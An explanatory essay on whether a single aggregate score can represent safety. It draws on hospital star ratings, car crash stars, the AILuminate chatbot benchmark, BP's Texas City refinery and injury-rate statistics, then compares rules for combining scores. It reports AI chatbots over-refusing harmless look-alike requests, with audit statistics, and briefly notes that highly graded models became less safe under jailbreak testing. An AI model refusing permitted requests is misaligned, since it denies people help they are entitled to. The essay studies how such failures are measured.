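# Whether a single aggregate score can represent overall safety

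## Safety scores and the performance they stand for

A safety score is a number or grade that stands for how safe something is. New cars in Europe receive up to five stars. In the early 2000s, health care organisations in England received an annual star rating. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that this rating reduced about 50 kinds of targets to one summary score. AI systems now receive percentages, letter grades and labels such as "Very Good". People use these scores to decide which car to buy, whether to sack a hospital manager, or which chatbot to choose for a school.

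A hospital's safety performance includes everything it does that affects whether patients come to harm, and nobody measures all of that. People instead measure indicators, which are single measurements used as signs of some part of performance, such as the infection rate on a ward or the share of harmful requests with which a chatbot complies. An aggregate score is one number or grade computed from many separate measurements. Statisticians often call it a composite indicator. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) requires the compiler to combine the indicators "on the basis of an underlying model", so someone must have a view of what safety consists of before the indicators are combined.

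A target is a level of an indicator or score that carries a reward or a penalty. *Central Government and Frontline Performance*, a study of British public services, describes targets as an indicator plus "a specified level of required attainment". For example, if the indicator is an infection rate, a rate below 2 percent is a target when someone can be dismissed for missing it.

### From a test prompt to a published grade

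AI developers and outside testers measure safety largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. AILuminate, published by the non-profit consortium MLCommons, is convenient to follow from start to finish because MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* sets out each step.

The smallest unit is the item, which here is one prompt that imitates what a user with malicious or vulnerable intent might type. Testers send the prompt to the system and record the response. Other AI models, called "evaluator models", then classify the response as either breaking a written standard or not. The result depends a good deal on the standard. Under AILuminate's rules on medical and legal advice, for instance, an answer with a disclaimer can pass where the same answer without one fails.

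According to MLCommons, the official AILuminate test has 12,000 private prompts per language, spread over twelve hazard categories. Its raw result is the percentage of responses that violate the standard. MLCommons converts this percentage into a grade by comparing it with the result of a reference system, a composite of two small, freely available models that do well on the test. A system with less than half as many violating responses as the reference earns "Very Good". One with between half and one and a half times as many earns "Good", and systems with more earn "Fair" or "Poor". "Excellent" requires a violation rate below 0.1 percent, regardless of the reference system's result.

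Some invented figures show what happens to the information on the way up. Suppose the reference system gives 240 violating responses to the 12,000 prompts. A system with 119 is then "Very Good" and a system with 121 is "Good", although two responses in 12,000 separate them. A system with 350 is also "Good", although it fails almost three times as often as the one with 121. From the overall grade alone a reader cannot tell these last two apart, nor see which prompts either of them failed. (MLCommons does publish a grade for each hazard as well, for readers who look further.)

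A suite is a set of several benchmarks. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the AILuminate suite had grown to 59,624 prompts by 2026, with tests in several languages and tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards. A publisher can grade each benchmark in a suite separately or combine the results into a single score. Some published grades are even less directly tied to test prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades whole companies across six domains, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index's scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves.

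### Refusal and over-refusal

Each item in a typical chatbot safety test is a request, and the model either complies or refuses, often using a stock apology when it refuses. Refusing is correct when the request is harmful, but refusing a request that only looks harmful is a mistake called over-refusal, or false refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates the difference with pairs of questions that share a verb. A model should decline to explain how to blow up a house but should explain how to blow up a balloon. It should not help anyone shoot a person, but it should help a tourist find where to shoot a good photo.

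Testers therefore need to count two errors, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones that look similar, and each error needs its own test items. A program that answered every message with the same apology would get a perfect score on the harmful requests and zero on the harmless ones. Testers also can't infer one error rate from the other. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation between them. Marking the harmless items takes some care, because a model may seem to answer the balloon question but give only half an answer buried in warnings. Kim and Kim count such cases separately from genuine compliance.

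Some official tests check for both errors. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets out two banks of at least 500 questions each, one for questions a model must refuse and one for questions it must not refuse.

### Three uses of a performance number

People can use a score in quite different ways. In *Public Service Management by Numbers*, Hood (2007) named three common ways governments manage with numbers: intelligence, rankings and targets. Intelligence means background information for policymakers, managers or users of a service, in the definition that the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2013) takes from Hood's later work. Rankings compare units with one another. Targets set a minimum that each unit has to reach.

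The hospital infection rate can serve as intelligence, a ranking or a target. When it serves as intelligence, an official at the health ministry notices a high figure and telephones the hospital to ask about it. When it serves as a ranking, a newspaper lists all the hospitals in order of their rates. When it serves as a target, the ministry dismisses the manager of any hospital with a rate above 2 percent.

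Suppose the usual way of counting misses a third of infections at every hospital. The official has a fair chance of discovering this when she telephones. The newspaper's table still ranks the hospitals correctly, because every rate is too low by the same proportion. The target fails, because a hospital with a true rate of 2.7 percent reports 1.8 percent and passes. An error that all the units share leaves their ranking intact but can put some of them on the wrong side of a fixed threshold, which is one reason why targets are the most demanding use of a measure.

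The other reason is that a target gives people a motive to change the number. A manager whose job depends on the infection rate may clean the wards better. He may also interpret "infection" more narrowly, or move nurses away from work that nobody counts. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in the 1970s about measures of the money supply. *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, by Hood and Piotrowska, quotes its popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It also describes a Soviet cartoon in which a factory meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. The factory has not falsified its output, but the planners have not got what they wanted. Gaming means meeting a target in ways that defeat its purpose or worsen what nobody measures. A target's value therefore depends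 on how good the measure remains after everyone with a stake in it has had time to respond.

Hood's distinction is less clear in practice. Rankings also tempt people to game the measure, as when teachers in a ranked school drill pupils for the test, and a ranking that decides who gets money works much like a target. Using a number as intelligence isn't always safe either, because managers can ignore a number that carries no consequences, and critics of the approach expect that many will. A single score may also serve all three purposes at once. MLCommons intends its benchmarks to guide developers, inform purchasers, and support standards bodies and policymakers. A developer who looks for weak spots is using the score as intelligence, and a purchaser who compares two products is using it as a ranking. A policymaker who writes a minimum grade into a rule is using it as a target, and needs much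 more from the score than the developer or purchaser does.

### Four claims that people read into a score

The use of a score is one matter and the conclusion that people draw from it is another. Readers of a safety score tend to draw one of four conclusions:

1. This system is safer than that one.
2. This system is safer than it was.
3. This system is safe enough.
4. This system is safe in every important respect.

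Car safety stars show how far a safety score can be from the performance it stands for. Euro NCAP, the European programme that tests new cars, awards zero to five stars for protection in a crash, crash avoidance and ease of rescue afterwards (*How to Read the Stars*). A buyer comparing two small hatchbacks from the same test year, one with five stars and one with three, has good reason to think the first is safer. But Euro NCAP warns that only cars of similar size and mass can be compared, so the stars do not show whether a five-star city car is safer than a four-star van. The gap between two scores also has to be larger than the error in them. In *Ranking Academic Research Performance*, Dixon and Hood (2016) work through an imaginary league table of 100 university submissions with about as much error as real school tables, and find that the second and third quarters of the table are almost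 impossible to tell apart.

A score can show that something has become safer only if the scoring criteria stay the same. Euro NCAP tightens its criteria every three years and lets each rating expire after six. This is sensible if the aim is to push manufacturers, but it means that a new four-star model may well protect its driver better than its five-star predecessor did. Dixon and Hood make the same point with four invented universities. One climbs from last place to second over three rounds of assessment because the assessors change their weights, even though the university itself stays the same. AILuminate's grades carry a similar risk. Most of them are relative to a reference system, so an unchanged chatbot can drop a grade if MLCommons adopts a better reference.

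Comparing systems cannot show whether one is safe enough, because someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable in a given use. A car with zero stars still meets the legal standards and can be sold. An older version of Euro NCAP's guide says that a poorly rated car "is not necessarily unsafe", only less safe than better-rated competitors. The Chinese standard sets an explicit threshold for AI by requiring at least 90 percent of a service's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. A service can therefore pass even if one in ten of those outputs is flawed. That may be acceptable for a tool that drafts advertising copy, but it is harder to accept in one that counsels people in distress, and the standard does ask for extra protection in such sensitive settings.

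The claim that a system is safe in every important respect is the most demanding of the four, and the stars cannot support it. Euro NCAP tests for whiplash and automatic braking, but it does not carry out destructive rear-end crash tests, because severe collisions from behind are relatively rare. A five-star rating therefore does not show what happens to people in the back seat when a lorry runs into the car from behind. Euro NCAP's 2026 rules also introduced a requirement that electrically powered outside door handles still work after a crash, so that rescuers can get in (Euro NCAP, 2025). Before then, a car could earn five stars without meeting it. The comparison between the two hatchbacks still holds for the kinds of crash in the test, but a single serious failure outside the test is enough to make the claim of safety in every important respect false.

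AI safety grades work in much the same way. MLCommons says a good grade indicates that a system has lower relative risk within the tested scope, "not that it is risk free", and its safety test covers single exchanges, not long conversations. Several leading models rated "Good" or "Very Good" for ordinary use became less safe when testers tried to jailbreak them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

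### The question, and who needs an answer

An aggregate score faithfully represents the safety of a whole system or organisation only if the conclusions people draw from it about the whole performance are true. An accurate score can fail this test. Even if every one of 12,000 responses is marked correctly, the grade can still mislead a reader who takes it to cover something the prompts never tested.

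People who build composite indicators have long argued about whether to produce a single figure. The OECD handbook describes the dispute without trying to settle it. One camp holds that a single figure can capture something real and that policymakers will not pay attention without one. The other would stop at a good set of separate indicators, because it considers the weights used to combine them arbitrary. Both have a point, and much depends on who is reading the score and for what purpose.

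A school that buys a chatbot for its pupils is unlikely to run thousands of test prompts itself. It needs to know whether a safety grade based on single exchanges, designed with adults in mind, is at all relevant to a fourteen-year-old who talks to the chatbot every night. If it isn't, the school still faces a risk it believes it has avoided.

The danger is larger for a regulator, because it can turn a score into a target for a whole industry. If the score leaves out something important, systems that are dangerous in that respect will pass, and every developer will have a reason to spend its safety budget elsewhere.

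Developers need to know whether a single score can represent overall safety because they have to find a model's weaknesses and decide whether to release it. They are also best placed to raise the score without making the model safer, and they may not be able to tell from a rising score alone whether the model has improved.

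## What it takes for a measured part to represent the whole

A safety score always measures only part of performance, so its value depends on how that part relates to the rest. Bevan and Hood call the assumption that the part represents the whole well enough "synecdoche", after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole, as "hands" stands for sailors in "all hands". They were writing about English hospitals under government targets, but the requirements they give for this assumption apply to any safety score.

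### The parts of a performance

Someone first has to decide which part of the performance has priority. Bevan and Hood call this part α and everything else β. The available measures of α vary in quality, and some of α has no usable data. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials" and "tin openers" from an earlier study of performance indicators by Carter and colleagues. A dial, like a speedometer, gives a reading that people can act on directly, while a tin opener only gives them a reason to investigate. For example, a high death rate may mean that a hospital's surgeons are poor or that the hospital accepts the sickest patients, and an inspector has to find out which.

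| Part of performance | Symbol | What measures exist | Example from a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-measured | α_g | Good ones ("dials") | How long patients wait |
| Poorly measured | α_i | Imperfect ones ("tin openers") | Quality of surgery, judged by death rates |
| Unmeasured | α_n | No usable data | Whether most treatments made patients better |
| Excluded | β | Not a priority, so no target | Follow-up appointments, where targets cover only first ones |

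Bevan and Hood write M[α_g] for the readings on the dials and M[α_i] for the readings from the tin openers. The case for trusting a score built from these readings needs four premises:

1. Coverage: leaving out β and α_n does not matter.
2. Accuracy: M[α_g] alone, or M[α_g] together with M[α_i], is an adequate basis for judging performance.
3. Distribution: it does not matter how good and bad results are spread among patients, wards or sites.
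4. Gaming: people rarely respond to the target by subverting it.

If all four assumptions hold, a good score means good performance. Bevan and Hood call them "heroic", although there are some arguments for each.

### How the premises hold up

Coverage is the easiest requirement to defend in principle. A government that sets priorities has already decided that some things matter less, and a manager can't prioritize everything. This justifies leaving out β, the lower-priority areas, if the government chose well. It doesn't justify leaving out α_n, the things the government considers important but has no data on. Waiting times are easy to record, while the effect of a treatment on a patient's health is expensive and difficult to establish, so the gaps tend to be in clinical care. Bevan and Hood cite a 2004 study by Rowan and colleagues, who found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings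 and the clinical quality of their adult critical care. In the 1990s, very many children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The star ratings did not count deaths of that kind, so such deaths would not have lowered the hospital's rating.

An overall figure can be accurate even if the individual measurements are slightly off. When an ambulance service times thousands of calls, and some crews record their arrival slightly early and others slightly late, the errors cancel out. But timing more calls does not correct for differences in how services interpret the definitions. English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that they classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent, so two services that both reported 75 percent could have been describing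 very different sets of patients.

Random errors also fail to cancel when the events are rare. Bevan and Hood put the death rate in surgery at about 2 percent. A surgeon with that underlying rate who performs 100 operations a year will have no deaths in about one year out of seven, and four or more deaths about as often. A league table would place the same surgeon near the top in some years and near the bottom in others.

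There is also a trade-off between coverage and accuracy. A regulator who relies only on dials gets accurate figures about a narrow part of performance. If she adds the less accurate tin openers, she covers more but gets more false alarms and more false reassurance. Bevan and Hood point to a model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in which people are rewarded for measured results while important parts of their job go unmeasured. Serious distortion remains whether the regulator uses a few good signals or many poor ones.

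Ignoring how harms are distributed makes sense when one harm is as bad as another. A ministry that wants as few infections as possible has no reason to care which ward it prevents one on. But a patient is treated by a single surgical team, whose care may be much better or worse than the hospital's average. Under the star ratings, a hospital with three stars could contain a very poor clinical service, and a hospital with none could contain an excellent one. Threshold targets can widen these differences. An ambulance service can reach 75 percent of its emergencies in time by serving the towns quickly and leaving most of the countryside in the other 25 percent. Critics alleged that some English services had moved ambulance depots from rural to urban areas.

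The premise about gaming depends on who works in the service. Bevan and Hood distinguish four types of people. "Saints" report their own failures, while "honest triers" neither report nor hide theirs. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but will play the system when they can, and "rational maniacs" reject the goals and falsify data to conceal what they do. The premise can hold if most people are saints or honest triers and stay that way once targets are in place, or if the well-measured part is so large that little room for gaming remains.

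Some organisations do report their own poor results. St George's, an NHS trust, twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme, and it suspended the programme before the government withdrew its status. But honesty puts managers at a disadvantage when a rival reports better figures dishonestly, and honest managers learn from this. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good. One target required family doctors in England to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told an evidently surprised Tony Blair that, as a result, patients in many places could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead.

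### Four explanations of one good score

Suppose an ambulance service reports that it reached 76 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, just above its target. Bevan and Hood list four situations that would produce such a report. The examples here are invented.

- All is well. Crews have become faster, and the rest of the service is as good as the government would wish.
- The service has bought its gains with losses elsewhere. Crews reach cardiac arrests sooner because managers have taken vehicles away from less urgent calls, and an old man with a broken hip waits four hours on his kitchen floor.
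- The service has hit the target and missed the point. A paramedic on a motorcycle arrives after seven minutes and stops the clock, but the patient needs a hospital and the motorcycle cannot take him there.
- The service has manipulated the figures. It missed the target, and someone has entered arrivals at eight minutes and forty seconds as arrivals at seven minutes fifty-five.

Nobody can tell from the 76 percent alone which of the four explanations is right, and a better figure would not help, since all four could produce that too. A good score is evidence for the first explanation only to the extent that the other three are unlikely, and a regulator needs other evidence to judge that. To detect losses elsewhere, she has to look at what the score leaves out. To find out whether the service has failed its purpose despite a good score, she needs to know what happened to the patients. To detect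 manipulation, she needs the original call records. A bad score is usually easier to interpret, because few managers have a reason to make their service look worse than it is.

### Injury rates and explosions at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review. BP formed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel interviewed more than 700 people and examined all five of BP's U.S. refineries. Its evidence concerns how BP judged its own safety, as it did not investigate the cause of the explosion.

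The panel separated two kinds of safety. Personal safety concerns accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including people who live nearby. Before the explosion, BP judged both mainly by injury rates and took falling rates as a sign that process safety was under control.

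This mistake was understandable. The panel itself believed that most accidents of both kinds stem from faulty management systems, so it was reasonable to hope that a company good at preventing falls would also be good at preventing explosions. Injury figures were also easy to get because American employers have to record them, while the industry had no agreed measure of process safety. Other refining companies used injury rates in the same way.

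The hope failed because the two kinds of accident need different precautions. Training, protective equipment, and machine guards prevent most injuries to individual workers, while preventing an explosion takes sound design, working alarms, and regular inspection of pipes and pressure vessels. Explosions are also so rare that in most years they add nothing to the injury count, so the count can fall while the danger of an explosion grows.

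BP's figures from the years before the accident fit this account. Managers told a committee of the company's board that overall safety performance, measured by injury frequency, had improved by 16 percent in 2003 and 6 percent in 2004. At the Texas City refinery, incidents in which material leaked from pipes or equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. The measure reported to the board committee could therefore improve while an important warning sign at one site rose by about half. Because the injury figures cover the whole company, they do not show whether injuries fell at Texas City itself.

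The premises about distribution and accuracy failed too. As safety reports moved up through BP, each level combined the figures from the level below, until senior managers no longer saw figures for individual refineries. The refineries differed enormously. In 2005 the one in Toledo had 99 leaks, while none of the other three outside Texas City had more than 17. Some of the figures could not sensibly be combined because the refineries were counting different things. At the end of 2005 Toledo reported 1,803 overdue pipe inspections and the refinery in Carson, California, reported 362, but Toledo was counting single points on a pipe, while Carson was counting whole piping systems, each with many such points.

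After three serious incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, BP itself acknowledged that injury figures could "provide a false sense of security". Its safety staff later undertook to monitor leaks and overdue inspections, but later reports to the board committee did not discuss the results. The report on 2005 said that BP's performance, excluding Texas City, was in line with its historical trend of improvement. This treated the explosion there as an exception to the trend, but it was evidence that the trend had never covered explosions. In Bevan and Hood's terms, BP read a fairly good dial for personal injuries as a dial for safety as a whole, and did not use its count of leaks as a tin opener.

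### How much of an injury rate is chance

An injury rate may not even be a good dial for injuries. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, examined the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR, which American companies use to compare contractors and to assess managers. An injury or illness is recordable if, for example, it needs treatment beyond first aid or keeps someone off work. The rate is

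TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

and since 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, it roughly equals the percentage of workers hurt in a year. A cut that needs four stitches counts as much as a death. A falling girder that narrowly misses someone does not count at all.

Hallowell and colleagues treated each hour of work as a trial with a tiny chance of an injury, and asked how far luck alone could move the rate. If p is the number of incidents divided by the number of hours n, the range of underlying rates compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, with z = 1.96, runs between

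[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

and multiplying both ends by 200,000 turns them into TRIRs. A company with one incident in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.0, but its underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66.

A larger company's TRIR is more precise, but less so than one might expect. In one of the paper's invented examples, a firm with seven incidents in 980,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.4, and a firm with 24 in six million hours has a TRIR of 0.8. The ranges around these rates (0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19) overlap, so the second firm may not be safer, even though it appears nearly twice as safe. If the two firms were equally safe, the smaller one would still have seven or more of the 31 incidents about 13 percent of the time. To report a TRIR of 1.0 with a range only 0.1 wide, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees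 for a year.

Hallowell and colleagues then used 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies to test how well a company's past rates predicted its later ones. They concluded that 96 to 98 percent of the variation in TRIR was random, and that useful prediction needed at least 100 months of data. A bonus for managers after a year with a low TRIR therefore mostly rewards luck. Differences that last for a decade may well be real, however, and the researchers accept that the rate can be used to compare whole industries over long periods.

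They also found no association between TRIR and deaths. This matters more for whether a part can represent the whole, because many safety managers have believed the opposite since the work of H. W. Heinrich, whose "safety pyramid" holds that minor and serious injuries occur in fixed ratios and have the same causes. If he were right, fewer minor injuries would mean fewer deaths. The evidence against him is suggestive but not conclusive, because deaths are much rarer than recordable injuries, and even ten large companies may have too few to reveal a modest link. Still, anyone who uses injuries as a stand-in for deaths needs some evidence of a link, and these records did not provide it. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023) write in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* that TRIR was never explicitly intended for comparing safety performance, although it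 has been the dominant indicator for more than 50 years.

### When a part can stand for the whole

Defenders of aggregate scores can fairly reply that every measure is partial. A doctor tests a few millilitres of blood and reasonably draws conclusions about all five litres. If partial measurement ruled out conclusions about the whole, people could know almost nothing about safety or anything else.

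A doctor can trust a small blood sample to represent the rest of a patient's blood because the heart has mixed it. A safety score also needs a reason to represent what it doesn't measure. The measured part may be a random sample of the whole, the unmeasured part may be correlated with it, or the unmeasured part may be too small to matter. Each of these reasons requires different evidence.

To take a random sample, assessors must have a list of everything in the whole, choose from it at random, and keep the people being assessed from knowing the choice in advance. Where this is possible, a small sample can give a precise estimate. BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, had more than 250,000 points at which inspectors were supposed to check the thickness of pipe walls, and consultants found about 20 percent of the checks overdue. A random sample of 1,000 points would have estimated that figure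 to within about 2.5 percentage points, and the margin would have been almost the same for a refinery ten times the size.

A random sample can estimate an average well but is poor at detecting rare faults. If one pipe out of 250,000 is about to burst, a sample of 1,000 has one chance in 250 of including it. If all 1,000 are sound, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.3 percent of the total, or 750 pipes, are faulty. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel similarly warned that a refinery could inspect the vast majority of its equipment on time and still have a catastrophic accident.

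The panel's consultants chose items they considered representative rather than sampling at random, and once they had found a deficiency they moved on to another topic. This established that all five refineries had problems with overdue inspections, but not how common the problems were. Random sampling is also impossible for dangers that nobody has thought to list. Prompts invented for a chatbot benchmark, however many there are, are not a random sample of what users will type.

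To show that the rest moves with the measured part, someone has to measure the rest at least once, independently and in many places. Rowan and colleagues did this for critical care and Hallowell and colleagues for deaths on construction sites, and neither group found the link. Even if there is a link, it may be too weak for the measured part to represent the whole. Suppose that hospitals' results on the measured part and on the rest both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.7, which most social scientists would consider strong. About a quarter of the hospitals in the better half on the measured part will be in the worse half on the rest.

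Well-run hospitals may have both clean wards and careful surgeons because good management produces both, but Goodhart's law suggests that this correlation will weaken once a ministry pays for clean wards alone. Evidence that a part represents the whole therefore has to come from a time when people already knew what the measure was for. Bevan and Hood illustrate this with Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, and Bevan and Hood expect that he would have stayed below the method's threshold if he had known it.

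The claim that the unmeasured part is too small to matter has to be about harm, not the number of incidents. Explosions are a negligible share of accidents at refineries, but one killed 15 people. Anyone making the claim has to list the ways harm could arise outside the measured part and estimate how likely and how bad each would be. For events that have not yet happened, the estimates have to come from engineers who study the equipment, because a clean record proves little. If five refineries run for six years without an explosion, we can rule out only rates above about one explosion per refinery every ten years, at 95 percent confidence.

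An area of performance that is negligible when a government chooses its targets may not stay negligible, because people shift effort away from whatever the targets don't cover. One large English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

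## Combining several kinds of safety into one number

A chatbot can be good at refusing to help with fraud and bad at refusing to help with weapons. Anyone who gives it a single score has to decide how much the strength makes up for the weakness, however accurate the measurements are. Suppose testers know the exact pass rates (the share of requests correctly refused) of two hypothetical chatbots, A and B, on four kinds of harmful request.

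| Chatbot | Fraud | Hate | Self-harm | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| B | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Chatbot A is 11 points better on fraud, hate and self-harm, and 28 points worse on weapons. People who accept all eight figures can still disagree about which chatbot is safer, because the answer depends on the rule that combines each chatbot's four pass rates into one score.

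### Two means and a minimum

Write x₁ to xₙ for the pass rates and w₁ to wₙ for their weights, which add up to 1. Three simple rules are:

- weighted mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
- geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ
- minimum = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

With a weight of 0.25 on each kind of request, they give these scores:

| Rule | A | B | Safer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.893 | 0.880 | A |
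| Geometric mean | 0.874 | 0.880 | B |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.88 | B |

The rules disagree because they allow different amounts of compensation, meaning how far a good result on one component can make up for a bad result on another. Under the weighted mean, one point gained on fraud always cancels one point lost on weapons, whether the weapons rate falls from 99 to 98 percent or from 2 to 1. A could drop to 55 percent on weapons and still tie with B. Under the geometric mean, the weaker a component gets, the more points it takes elsewhere to offset a further loss. At A's present rates, offsetting one point lost on weapons takes about 1.65 points on fraud, and a pass rate of zero on any component makes the whole score zero. The minimum allows no compensation.

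The OECD handbook on composite indicators, written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains that the weights in both kinds of mean are exchange rates, although most people read them as statements of importance. Most composite indicators use equal weights, which look neutral but here imply that a point of protection against weapons requests is worth exactly a point of protection against fraud. If weapons have weight w and the other three share the rest equally, A scores 0.99 − 0.39w, while B scores 0.88 whatever the weights. B overtakes A once w exceeds 0.11 ÷ 0.39, or about 0.282, barely above the 0.25 that equal weighting assigns.

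A publisher can cross that line without meaning to. Suppose it lists chemical and biological weapons as separate categories, and A passes 60 percent of the prompts in each. Weapons now make up two of five categories, and A's mean falls to 0.834, well below B's. The handbook warns compilers about this effect: if they give every indicator the same weight, the topic with the most indicators has the most influence. (Similar benchmarks can distort a score in a related way, by counting the same thing twice.)

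The handbook illustrates the geometric mean with two countries that have four indicators each. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on everything. Their ordinary means are both 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The geometric mean also gives countries more reason to improve their weak indicators. If the uneven country raises one of its weak indicators by one unit, its score rises by 19 percent, while the same improvement raises the even country's score by only 4 percent.

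That is a strong incentive to repair weaknesses, but it weakens when all the scores are fairly high, as safety scores tend to be. A overtakes B again on the geometric mean if its weapons score rises by just two points, to 62 percent, and few people who worry about weapons would be reassured by that. The arithmetic and geometric means are both power means, and some others in that family penalise low scores more heavily. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) point out that a power mean is an ordinary mean on a transformed scale, so on that scale it has the ordinary mean's drawbacks, including letting high scores compensate for low ones.

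Another, less familiar weakness of the geometric mean is that the result depends on whether the compiler counts passes or failures. A's failure rates are 1, 1, 1 and 40 percent, and their geometric mean is about 2.5 percent. B's is 12 percent. This makes A look nearly five times as safe as B, although the data haven't changed. The ordinary mean favours A slightly whether the compiler counts passes or failures.

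Multiplying failure rates makes sense for some systems. Suppose a refinery fire can happen only if an alarm and a relief valve both fail, and that they fail independently. If one fails 1 percent of the time and the other 39 percent, both fail 0.39 percent of the time. If each fails 20 percent of the time, both fail 4 percent of the time. The average failure rate is 20 percent in both cases, but the refinery with uneven rates is about ten times safer because one excellent barrier is enough to stop the fire. A chatbot's refusals do not protect people in this way, because reliably refusing to help with fraud does not hinder someone who wants instructions for a weapon.

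The right rule therefore depends on how failures lead to harm. Adding the components assumes that each causes harm separately. The OECD handbook gives a counterexample from ecology, where the combined harm to plants from several acidifying pollutants is substantially greater than the sum of their separate effects. An index that adds those pollutants will understate the damage in places that have all of them.

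The minimum scores each chatbot by its worst component, which has some appeal for these two because a malicious user needs only one weak spot. But it ignores the other components. A third chatbot that passed 60 percent on all four kinds of request would tie with A, and A's developer could let its other three rates fall to 60 without lowering its score. The minimum also counts 60 percent on hate the same as 60 percent on weapons. Using it assumes that the prompts are equally hard, so a system can get a bad score because someone wrote unusually devious prompts for one category.

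In practice, pass rates are estimated from samples, so the minimum is also sensitive to chance. If a chatbot's true pass rate is 88 percent in each of twelve categories, and each category is tested with 100 prompts, the lowest measured rate will be around 83 percent on average. Adding more categories lowers the expected minimum further, even though the chatbot is no worse.

### Expected harm as a common unit

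None of these rules takes any account of what happens after a failure. The best case for a single number begins there. If we know how often each kind of request arrives, how often the system fails, and how much harm each failure does, we can express every failure in the same unit and add them up:

expected harm = sum over all kinds of request of (exposure × failure rate × severity)

Exposure is the number of requests of that kind. Suppose that A and B each receive one request of each kind and that a failure on weapons does 100 times as much harm as a failure on anything else. The severities are then 1, 1, 1 and 100.

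- A: 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.40 × 100 = 40.03
- B: 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.12 × 100 = 12.36

B does less than a third as much harm. The calculation lets fewer failures of one kind fully offset more failures of another. Anyone who accepts the severities has to accept this too, because they imply that preventing 100 ordinary failures is as good as preventing one failure on weapons. Insurers price very different risks in much the same way.

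This method also partly addresses the complaint that weights are arbitrary. Expected harm is proportional to a weighted mean of the failure rates, with each weight proportional to exposure times severity. In the example, weapons get 97 percent of the weight. That figure follows from empirical claims about exposure and severity, which people can debate using evidence.

They do not always need to settle the argument, either. With equal exposure, B does less harm than A as long as a weapons failure is more than about 1.2 times as bad as any other failure. Two people who think it is ten times and a thousand times as bad, respectively, can therefore agree to buy B. They will find it harder to agree on whether A is safe enough to use, since its expected harm is 4.03 by the first estimate and 400.03 by the second.

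#### Disputed severities

The severity of some harms is fairly easy to estimate. For example, a bank knows what an average fraud costs. It is much harder to say how many frauds are as bad as one suicide, and we can't find that out by testing.

The OECD handbook describes several ways of getting weights from people. Experts can divide a budget of 100 points among the indicators, members of the public can say how concerned they are about each issue, or a panel can compare the indicators two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9. The results depend a good deal on the method. The handbook applied several weighting methods to the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries. Switching from equal weights to weights from paired comparisons moved South Korea from fifth to second and the Netherlands from sixth to eleventh.

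Each method has its own bias. Experts who divide up a budget may give extra points to problems they think governments have neglected, which is a judgement of urgency rather than importance. On a scale that stops at 9, someone who believes that one failure is 100 times worse than another can't express that in a single comparison. The handbook also says that when the choice is between broad goals such as the economy and the environment, the proper "experts" are ordinary voters. The same is surely true when weighing self-harm against fraud. A chemist can estimate how many people a weapon might kill, but has no special authority to decide how those deaths should be weighed against other people's losses.

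#### Exposure that depends on the user

Equal exposure was a convenient assumption. If the severities stay at 1, 1, 1 and 100 but weapons requests become rarer, A's expected harm falls below B's once there is fewer than one weapons request for every 85 requests of each other kind. At one per thousand, A's expected harm is 0.07 and B's is 0.37.

A bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions and a company that sells laboratory chemicals could each calculate expected harm correctly and reach opposite conclusions about which chatbot to buy, because their users make different requests. A publisher that issues one score for both buyers has to assume some mixture of requests, and the score will mislead any buyer whose users ask for something different.

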